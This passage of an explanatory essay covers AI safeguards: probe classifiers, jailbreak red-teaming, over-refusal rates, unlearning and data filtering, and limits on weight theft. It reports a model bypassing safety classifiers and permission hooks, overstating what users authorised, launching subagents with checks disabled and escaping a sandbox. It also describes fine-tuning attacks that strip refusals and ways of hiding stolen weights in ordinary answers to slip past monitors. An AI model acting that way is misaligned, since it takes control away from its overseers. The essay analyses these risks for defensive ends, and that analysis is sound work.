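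The final design adds a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it writes. If $a$ is the list of activations, the probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a second stage, which combines a probe with a larger classifier. The probe can afford to be jumpy, because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a closer look.

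In a trial on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations and used about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier that reads both sides. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. This standard is harder for attackers to meet than the half-detail standard used for the older systems, so the result may make the new system look slightly better by comparison.

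The probe also seems to detect different things from the larger classifier, so using both offers more protection than either alone. The two are somewhat independent, but it is hard to say how independent they would remain against an attacker who studied both.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). For some models and some kinds of harmful request, its experts now need longer to find them. In one example from the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of model and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

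A jailbreak that takes forty times as long as an earlier one can still be quick. If the earlier jailbreak took ten minutes, the later one took less than seven hours, or about a day's work for an expert. That would discourage someone who is curious, but not someone who has spent months planning an attack. The government also notes that protection varies between companies, so some of the systems counted in "every system" were probably much easier to break than others.

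The institute's results are consistent with Anthropic's, because how well the restrictions hold depends on who is attacking. During the bounty programme for the two-stage system without probes, nobody found a jailbreak that made it answer all the questions in full detail. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A clean result from 1,700 hours of red-teaming therefore depends on who did the red-teaming as well as on the system.

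Tests of newer models have been shorter. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Fable 5.1, and the firm spent about 74 hours sending it more than 6,500 requests for help attacking software. The firm found no universal jailbreak and could not produce a complete working attack with Fable 5.1 alone. It reported eleven possible breaches, but Anthropic reviewed them and judged that its policy allowed all the answers.

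This is encouraging but not strong evidence. The one complete bypass of the earlier single-classifier system took 100 hours to find, so a 74-hour search could easily have missed something similar. Anthropic also decided itself which results counted as breaches. The company is suitably careful in concluding that jailbreaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

### What ordinary users lose

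Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose ten in every million conversations are dangerous and a classifier catches 95 per cent of them. The table shows what happens at the refusal rates Anthropic has measured, assuming nearly all refusals are mistakes and the catch rate stays the same.

| Share of ordinary conversations blocked | Innocent conversations blocked per million | Innocent blocks for each dangerous one caught |
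|---|---|---|
| 44% (2025 prototype) | 440,000 | About 46,000 |
| 0.38% (2025 practical version) | 3,800 | About 400 |
| 0.05% (2026 version) | 500 | About 50 |

Blocking fifty harmless requests may be justified if it stops one would-be poisoner, but the blocks affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so chemists lose more useful answers than people who want help writing a speech.

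Anthropic now reroutes flagged requests to less capable models instead of refusing them. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications send requests that trigger the cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and those that trigger the biology safeguards to Claude Opus 5. Because the user still gets an answer, this reduces $L$, the harm from a wrong block in the inequality used for the Warsaw interlock, and lets the company use a more sensitive classifier. Rerouting also limits what an attacker gains by asking openly. In tests of Fable 5.1, the classifiers fired so consistently that the model's performance on cyber tasks was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

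A wrong block can do more damage when an agent is in the middle of a long job. While preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyber capability, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that this could slow, pause or stop tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

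Customers complain when a model keeps blocking legitimate requests, and the company can change the setting. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it accepted many such blocks in biology because misuse there "could potentially be catastrophic" (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*). In August 2026, it cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons stayed off limits.

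If nearly all the abandoned blocks were mistakes, the change reduced safety only slightly. The 85 per cent figure doesn't show whether they were, because it measures the number of blocks, not the number of harmful requests among them. The episode does show that a classifier's owner can configure how strict it is, even though the classifier itself is learned.

Anthropic also loosened its cyber safeguards, and tried to do so in a way that would favour defenders. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which users receive it. People who maintain a program usually have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The distinction is clever, but it separates defenders from attackers much less cleanly than airspeed separates planes in flight from planes on the ground.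 Attackers can read the source code of open-source software, and Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

### Checking the customer

If the company can't tell from the text of a request whether it came from a medical researcher or a poisoner, it can try to find out who sent it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards, through separate verification programmes for each field.

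OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers the model's most advanced cyber abilities first, then widen access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue.

Account checks provide information that no classifier can get from the wording of a question. They also make repeated attempts harder, because a company can link suspicious requests to one customer and close the account. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which gives it time to notice a pattern.

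The weakness is that the dangerous ability remains in the model, and a setting controls who can use it. A vetted customer might misuse it, a thief might steal that customer's login, or an employee might give an account the wrong level of access. The key switch on the petrochemical plant's safety controller had the same weakness.

The authorisation check, at least, has to happen in ordinary code before the conversation starts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A model that accepts such claims is poorly suited to controlling access, even if its judgement about chemistry is good.

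### Instructions and permissions

The same distinction matters even more for agents, which can be told not to do something while still having permission to do it. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer records and tells it not to delete any. If the agent's database account has permission to delete records, they are safe only while the agent understands the instruction, follows it through hours of work and never decides that a case is an exception. If the account lacks that permission, the database will reject any delete command the agent sends.

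While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (code that runs before an agent acts and can stop the action). Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched subagents, helpers that take on part of a job, with their permission checks disabled.

These events made up less than 0.01 per cent of the completions (single outputs from the model) that Anthropic monitored. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own, much like the factory workers who tape down a guard switch to clear a fault. At a rate just under 0.01 per cent, a business that ran ten million completions would still have nearly 1,000 such events.

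The disabled checks on the subagents are instructive because if an agent can start a subagent without permission checks, those checks are a setting the agent can change. Telling it not to would only add another instruction. A sturdier remedy is to keep the setting on a system for which the agent has no password, so that its subagents can never have more access than it has.

Even then, the code has to be free of exploitable mistakes. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. But the model is very good at finding and exploiting flaws, so a sandbox that would contain an ordinary program may not contain it. In another test, which left out some of the Firefox browser's usual defences, it turned known crashes in part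 of an old version of the browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials.

Narrow permissions also help against prompt injection, in which somebody plants orders for an agent in an email or web page that it will read. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on one external test of this. The test measures how often the model ignores planted orders, so the result describes a learned control. An example of an enforced software control is a program that fixes the list of people an assistant may write to before the assistant opens any messages. If the assistant can't edit the list, no message can add a name to it.

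If a rule lets an AI assistant email only people on an approved list, a planted message could still lead the assistant to send false information to somebody on the list. The rule would also block a reasonable email to a new client until a person approved it. If that happens forty times a day, the person will soon approve everything, as the Therac-25's operators did when they pressed "proceed". The designer has to choose permissions narrow enough to prevent serious harm but wide enough that the assistant rarely needs to ask for more.

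### Whether making attacks harder is enough

Developers do not need a perfect safeguard if they can make attacks so slow, costly and unreliable that most people give up. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a scientific process that has $N$ steps. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten test questions, so they give an attacker a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the process requires detailed answers throughout, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all of them is

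$$0.6^N$$

or about 0.6 per cent for ten steps.

Bypassing a safeguard can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two known bypasses on a set of difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. An amateur would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. But the gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a bypass that reduces accuracy less.

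The $0.6^N$ calculation also understates the risk, because it describes one person working alone and attackers can share what they find. Anthropic's 2025 programme tested the prototype that refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. No single report answered all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, but even the most resistant question was answered to that standard in four reports, so a group with access to all the reports would have had answers to all ten.

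*Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks, or to stop the models from accidentally causing harm during harmless ones. That is true, but defenders of software restrictions don't promise a foolproof method. The two sides disagree about how much harm the attacks that still succeed can cause.

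A safeguard that stops 99 attackers in 100 prevents most of the harm from a crime like fraud, but it is much less adequate against biological weapons, because the one attacker who gets through could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

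Tests of the next version gave mixed evidence of how much such a model helps. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, yet no team's report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. The model saved people a great deal of time but did not make their plans workable. While that remains true, a safeguard that keeps amateurs out removes much of the danger, but who gets past it will matter more as models improve.

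Defenders can also repair their safeguards after an attack, as Anthropic had to in the summer of 2026 after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. Notices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* record that the company suspended access to both models and later restored it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt still had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, someone with 100 tries would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

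The repair helps only against the technique Anthropic knew about, and the suspension also cut off every legitimate customer. But Anthropic could withdraw the models, change the safeguards and restore access, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.

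## Can a dangerous capability be left out of a model or removed from it?

This is possible up to a point. In the small models that researchers have tested, leaving out a body of specialised facts works fairly well, and teaching them back is slow. Hacking looks much harder to leave out, because it draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming.

Leaving a capability out of an AI model is like bolting a 727's rear stairs shut permanently instead of fitting a vane. A hijacker could not have forced anyone to open them, but passengers could not have used them at the gate. Similarly, a jailbreak cannot elicit an ability the model lacks, but legitimate users have to do without it too.

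Leaving out or removing a dangerous capability matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can strip away the other safeguards. If the capability is missing, they have to teach it to the model, which takes data and skill.

### How retraining undoes a safeguard

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. At each step, the computer adjusts the weights slightly to fit one batch of text. An attacker can fine-tune a model on answers that comply with harmful requests until it stops refusing. To test how durable a safeguard is, researchers run this attack themselves and count the steps, or the tokens of text, before the unwanted behaviour returns.

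In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a model that answers with nonsense is no use to an attacker. For every model, at least one attack raised the compliance score above 0.74.

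Five of those models had extra defences. One of these defences was TAR, a 2024 method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks fail. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided against using TAR in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because two later evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

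The same thing has happened to other defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best methods withstand several hundred. An inventor who tests a defence against a few chosen attacks has the same problem as the tester who tries random phrases on a gate.

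Developers rarely publish such tests for their own models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for testing against everything a new owner could do, including editing the weights directly and merging the model with another.

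### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is an attempt to erase knowledge from a model that already has it. One common method, RMU, works on the model's activations, the same intermediate numbers that Anthropic's probe reads. Let $a_f$ be the activations for text on the forbidden subject and $a_r$ the activations for other text. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\lVert a_f - u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a_r - a_r^{0} \rVert^2$$

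where $u$ is a random list of numbers, $a_r^{0}$ is what the activations for other text were before unlearning, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. Forbidden text comes to produce meaningless activations, while everything else stays much as it was.

The model then does badly on questions about the subject, but most of the knowledge seems to remain. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without changing the abilities themselves. Further fine-tuning removes the wrapper.

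Fine-tuning can also remove the protection by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles the activations for forbidden text. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A business that adapted such a model to its own documents might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

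Filtering keeps text on a dangerous subject out of the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted to leave out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They measured knowledge of related but fairly harmless facts as a safe substitute.

Their full filter works in two stages. First, a simple search looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects any that look dangerous. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. The team used the classifier only for the last part of one model's training, and otherwise removed every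 document the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of the total.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the biology test. The team saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could resist.

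Ten thousand steps is still not much work. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and 300 million tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect finding good data to be harder, and note that the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. That is a real obstacle for an amateur, but only one person has to overcome it. Retraining an open-weight model would be an expensive class break, because whoever does it can publish the result for everyone else.

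The models were also weak to begin with. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could correctly answer half the questions on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. It is easier to keep knowledge out of a model that would have learned only a little of it than out of a leading model.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested how well filtering training data works as models grow, using medicine as the subject to remove. The filter removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a news story could lose a sentence about a disease and keep the rest. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model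 trained with about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text, the model trained with tokens removed needed about 13 times as much text to catch up as a model that had gone through unlearning, which is a clear advantage but a far smaller factor. They also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

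### Looking the answer up

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

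This is a serious gap now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That is partly right, but a capable model can also explain a paper to someone who would not understand it alone, or combine several papers into a plan. Filtering therefore protects better against the use of facts that are hard to find than facts that are hard to understand.

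### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that one of O'Brien's filters caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of what it removed was hazardous. Their alternative, developed at Anthropic with outside researchers, trains the model on everything but steers the dangerous knowledge into a small reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

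In their main experiment the forbidden subject was biology, and the training text was English Wikipedia. Call the reserved weights $\theta_f$ and all the others $\theta_r$. Training treats each article in one of three ways:

- If a classifier has labelled the article as biology, only $\theta_f$ changes.
- If the article belongs to a sample of text known not to be biology, the computer sets $\theta_f$ to zero while the model reads it, so the model learns to manage without the reserved part.
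- Otherwise, training proceeds as normal and all the weights can change.

After training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero permanently.

Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, even biology text that the classifier misses mostly changes that part. The team measured this in a smaller experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They trained the model on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after the deletion its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent as many.

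The Wikipedia model had 254 million weights, and its training text contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. The table shows how much biology text it took to restore what each method had removed.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge | As a share of the biology in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens | About 10% |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens | About 60% |
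| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens | About 70% |
| Confining biology to a reserved part and deleting it | 92 million tokens | About 70% |

Unlearning had mostly hidden the biology, since a tenth of the text was enough to bring it back. After the other methods, the attacker had to teach the model biology almost from scratch. Confinement matched the stricter filter without discarding the chemistry and medicine articles, but it made training on general knowledge about 6 per cent less efficient. The model was tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues expect it to share the filtered models' weakness to information in the prompt.

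Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added a small module for each subject to every layer of the network, next to a core that is always on. If $h$ is the input to a layer, its output is

$$E_1(h) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i E_i(h)$$

where $E_1$ is the core, each other $E_i$ is a module, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. One model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and this held for models of up to 5 billion weights.

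The attack in these tests was mild, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text for each subject, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. It reversed most of the effect of unlearning, but the tests give little evidence of how the modules would hold up against a determined attacker. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a similar method to reinforcement learning, a kind of later training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. When a detector flags bad behaviour, the method updates only a disposable part of the model.

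Whether a module is sealed or only locked depends on who has the model. On its own computers, a company could use the setting $m_i$ to switch virology on for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. That is a configurable control, and a thief who copied all the weights would get the virology module too. If the company deletes the module before publishing the weights, the published model has no virology module to switch on.

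### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to remove a dangerous capability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a near-frontier model made by further training its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at breaking into software as the amount of further training increased. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

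Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of its choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks. The released version solved 81 per cent, and the older K3 solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore cancelled only

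$$\frac{90.5 - 81}{90.5 - 33.3} \approx 0.17$$

or about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker with a list of targets would hardly notice.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest goal than making the model safe. The cuts made a difference by that standard, because they lowered Kimi's score from above to below that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that got 85.7 per cent on the same test.

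A relative standard loosens as the frontier advances. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer that stays behind the frontier therefore delays the spread of hacking ability by months but does not stop it. Anyone can now download K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

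This was only a partial test of filtering, because Moonshot started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and filtered only the later stages of training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Doing the same for a model of Kimi's size would mean paying for its original training again, and filtering might still not work for hacking.

### Why hacking may be harder to remove than biology

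O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require special facts. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

Hacking is probably somewhere in between. It involves some specialised facts, such as the standard ways around a particular defence, and filtering can remove text about those. But much of the work is reading code, noticing where it does something its author did not intend, and testing a guess, as programmers do when they fix bugs. A model with general programming ability can work out a good deal of the rest of hacking, and removing that ability would take away most of the model's value.

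Biology and hacking also differ in where a model can find the answer. A model can't use general reasoning to work out the result of a laboratory experiment it has never read about. But a software flaw is in the program itself, and Moonshot's test supplied the source code. This makes hacking rather like O'Brien's open-book exam, which the filtered models could pass. It is also clear within seconds whether an attack on a computer has worked, so a model can learn from its mistakes as it goes, while a test of a biological method may take days.

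Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity from the rest of a model. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. A model could become bad at predicting these papers and still be good at finding bugs. The researchers acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

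Biology, too, takes skill as well as facts. Working out why an experiment failed is one such skill, and a model that is good at science in general may have much of it. Rathi and Radford note that their filter removes text *about* a subject, which is not quite the same as the text that builds ability in it.

### What defenders lose

The inequality used for the Warsaw interlock, $aH > nwL$, also applies to removal. Removing an ability blocks its legitimate uses along with the harmful ones, so $w$, the chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate use, is close to 1. Removal is then worthwhile only if legitimate uses are rare, losing them does little harm, or the danger is very great.

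Leaving out the details of how to make a virus more infectious is fairly easy to justify, because few people need them and the possible harm is enormous. Leaving out the surrounding knowledge is a greater loss, because vaccine research overlaps with weapons research. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing medical knowledge also made the model slightly worse at biology, though not at other subjects.

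Finding flaws in software is a much harder case, because defenders constantly need to do it. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own code, including old systems that seldom get a security review. The maintainers of such systems may have little money and may not be allowed to send their code to an outside company. If every open model were bad at finding flaws, these maintainers would lose a useful tool, while a well-funded attacker could pay to train the ability back in.

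Companies that keep their weights private can avoid some of this loss by offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to customers they have checked. Alternatively, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a database of sensitive documents only when it is working for a trusted user, which makes the model's ability to use information in its prompt an advantage. Developers of open-weight models can't vary access in these ways, because hospitals, security researchers and criminals all download the same file.

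## Which dangerous uses of AI pass through something physical that can be locked?

Stealing a model and moving a machine both depend on something physical that can be locked. A thief has to get an enormous file out of a building, and a robot can't hit anyone without power to its motors. Making a biological weapon also takes physical materials, but the most promising place to check for it relies on a computer program. Hacking, persuasion and written instructions involve almost nothing physical that could trigger a lock on the model.

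### Three tests

The Cooper vane worked because of its setting as much as its design. Three questions about that setting also apply to any proposed lock on AI:

- Does something measurable separate the forbidden use from the permitted one, as airspeed does?
- Does the dangerous act have to pass one physical point, as a parachutist had to pass the stairs?
- Is the lock out of the adversary's reach, as the vane was for everyone in the cabin?

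The vane did not get full marks itself, since a desperate hijacker could still have tried a forward door.

A little probability shows why the question about measurement matters so much. Suppose a lock reads some quantity and stops every act above a limit. Let $f$ be the share of forbidden acts it stops and $w$ the share of permitted acts it stops by mistake. Wherever the designer sets the limit,

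$$f - w \le D$$

where $D$ measures how differently the quantity is distributed for the two kinds of act. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. For airspeed, $D$ is practically 1. If $D$ is 0, a lock that stops 90 per cent of forbidden acts also stops 90 per cent of permitted ones. Better engineering of the lock can't help with that. The designer has to find something else to measure.

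### Slowing the theft of a model

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes its developer's other controls. The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more, while the answer to a question is tiny. Limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights could therefore slow a theft without holding up answers.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. The company hoped to lower the limits over time until a thief who had already broken in would have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed. An employee who needed access to the weights also had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic aimed these measures at criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary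 insiders, but not at governments that specifically target the company or insiders who already have access to systems that process the weights.

Security specialists grade such defences on a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers.

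*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for security level 5, which is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The model's weights stay in an enclave, a sealed-off network inside a single building, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave it. The cap is meant to hold even if every monitoring system misses the theft.

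Sending a file of $S$ bits at $r$ bits per second takes $S/r$ seconds. A terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. The table shows how long a thief would need to send the file and how much ordinary text the same connection could carry in that time, at two bytes per token.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Room for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 1,000,000 tokens per second |
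| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 625,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 62,500 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 6,250 tokens per second |

For a popular chatbot, total traffic separates theft from service poorly. If it sends a million tokens per second, it needs the whole 16 megabits just to answer its customers, and a cap that high would let the weights out in under a week. (Customers would notice if the thief took the whole connection. A thief who took a tenth of it would need about two months.)

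The cap suits research inside an AI company much better. At 100 kilobits per second, an enclave could still send out 540 million tokens a day, far more than its staff could read, while a thief would need two and a half years to copy the weights. The main case Thiergart and colleagues consider is a company close to automating its own AI research. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's working notes before an answer leaves, or sending out only plans for weaker models to carry out. They say the cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need. Where that isn't true, they say other controls are necessary.

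A cap on the network covers only one way of getting the weights out. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so the draft also requires guarded entrances and a rule that people work in pairs near the most sensitive equipment. A rival can also train a new model on the old one's answers without having the weights, and no cap can prevent that without cutting off customers too.

The cap also has to be out of the intruder's reach. If it is a number in a router's settings, whoever takes over the router can raise it. Using a line whose electronics cannot signal faster than 100 kilobits per second prevents this. Because nobody can raise such a cap, larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Companies often want to train one model across several sites, which requires exchanging huge amounts of data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule might make this infeasible.

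### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A patient thief who controls a company's servers could hide a language model's weights in its replies to customers. The model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and a server could use those choices as a code, for example by picking "large" for a 1 and "big" for a 0. The replies would look normal, and the thief would only have to pose as a customer to collect them.

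A developer can catch a thief hiding stolen data in a model's answers by having a second, trusted computer regenerate them. The model picks each token using its probabilities and a list of random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so the second computer can rerun the prompt with the same seed and check whether it gets the same answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimated that for one model this check would leave a thief less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to hide data in. If a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

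Replaying an answer is less exact than it sounds, because tiny rounding differences between computers sometimes change which token wins. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models and found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers. An alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless. Their monitor instead builds up evidence over many answers. In simplified form, it starts with a score $M = 1$ and after each answer multiplies it by

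$$1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly each answer counts. Honest traffic gives the score no tendency to grow. The alarm sounds at 200, and the chance that an honest server ever sets it off is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs, provided that the traffic stays like the traffic used to set it up.

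If a thief did not know the seed, the monitor caught them after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. A thief who knew the seed could limit tampering to places where two tokens were almost tied, which is where honest mismatches usually occur. On one model, this thief hid about 0.03 bits per token without setting off the alarm in any of the test's 250 answers.

At that rate, a service sending a million tokens per second would take a little over eight years to leak a terabyte, by which time the model would be worthless. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or a handful of long answers. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect large files, but passwords, keys and short descriptions of a research breakthrough need some other protection.

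Replaying answers is done in software, so it lacks the vane's simplicity, but it provides a better quantity to measure. Traffic that can't be explained by the model's own calculations distinguishes theft from normal service fairly well, whereas total traffic barely does.

### One-way links and isolated networks

A data diode is a connection that can carry data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so no password or programming error can make it send data back.

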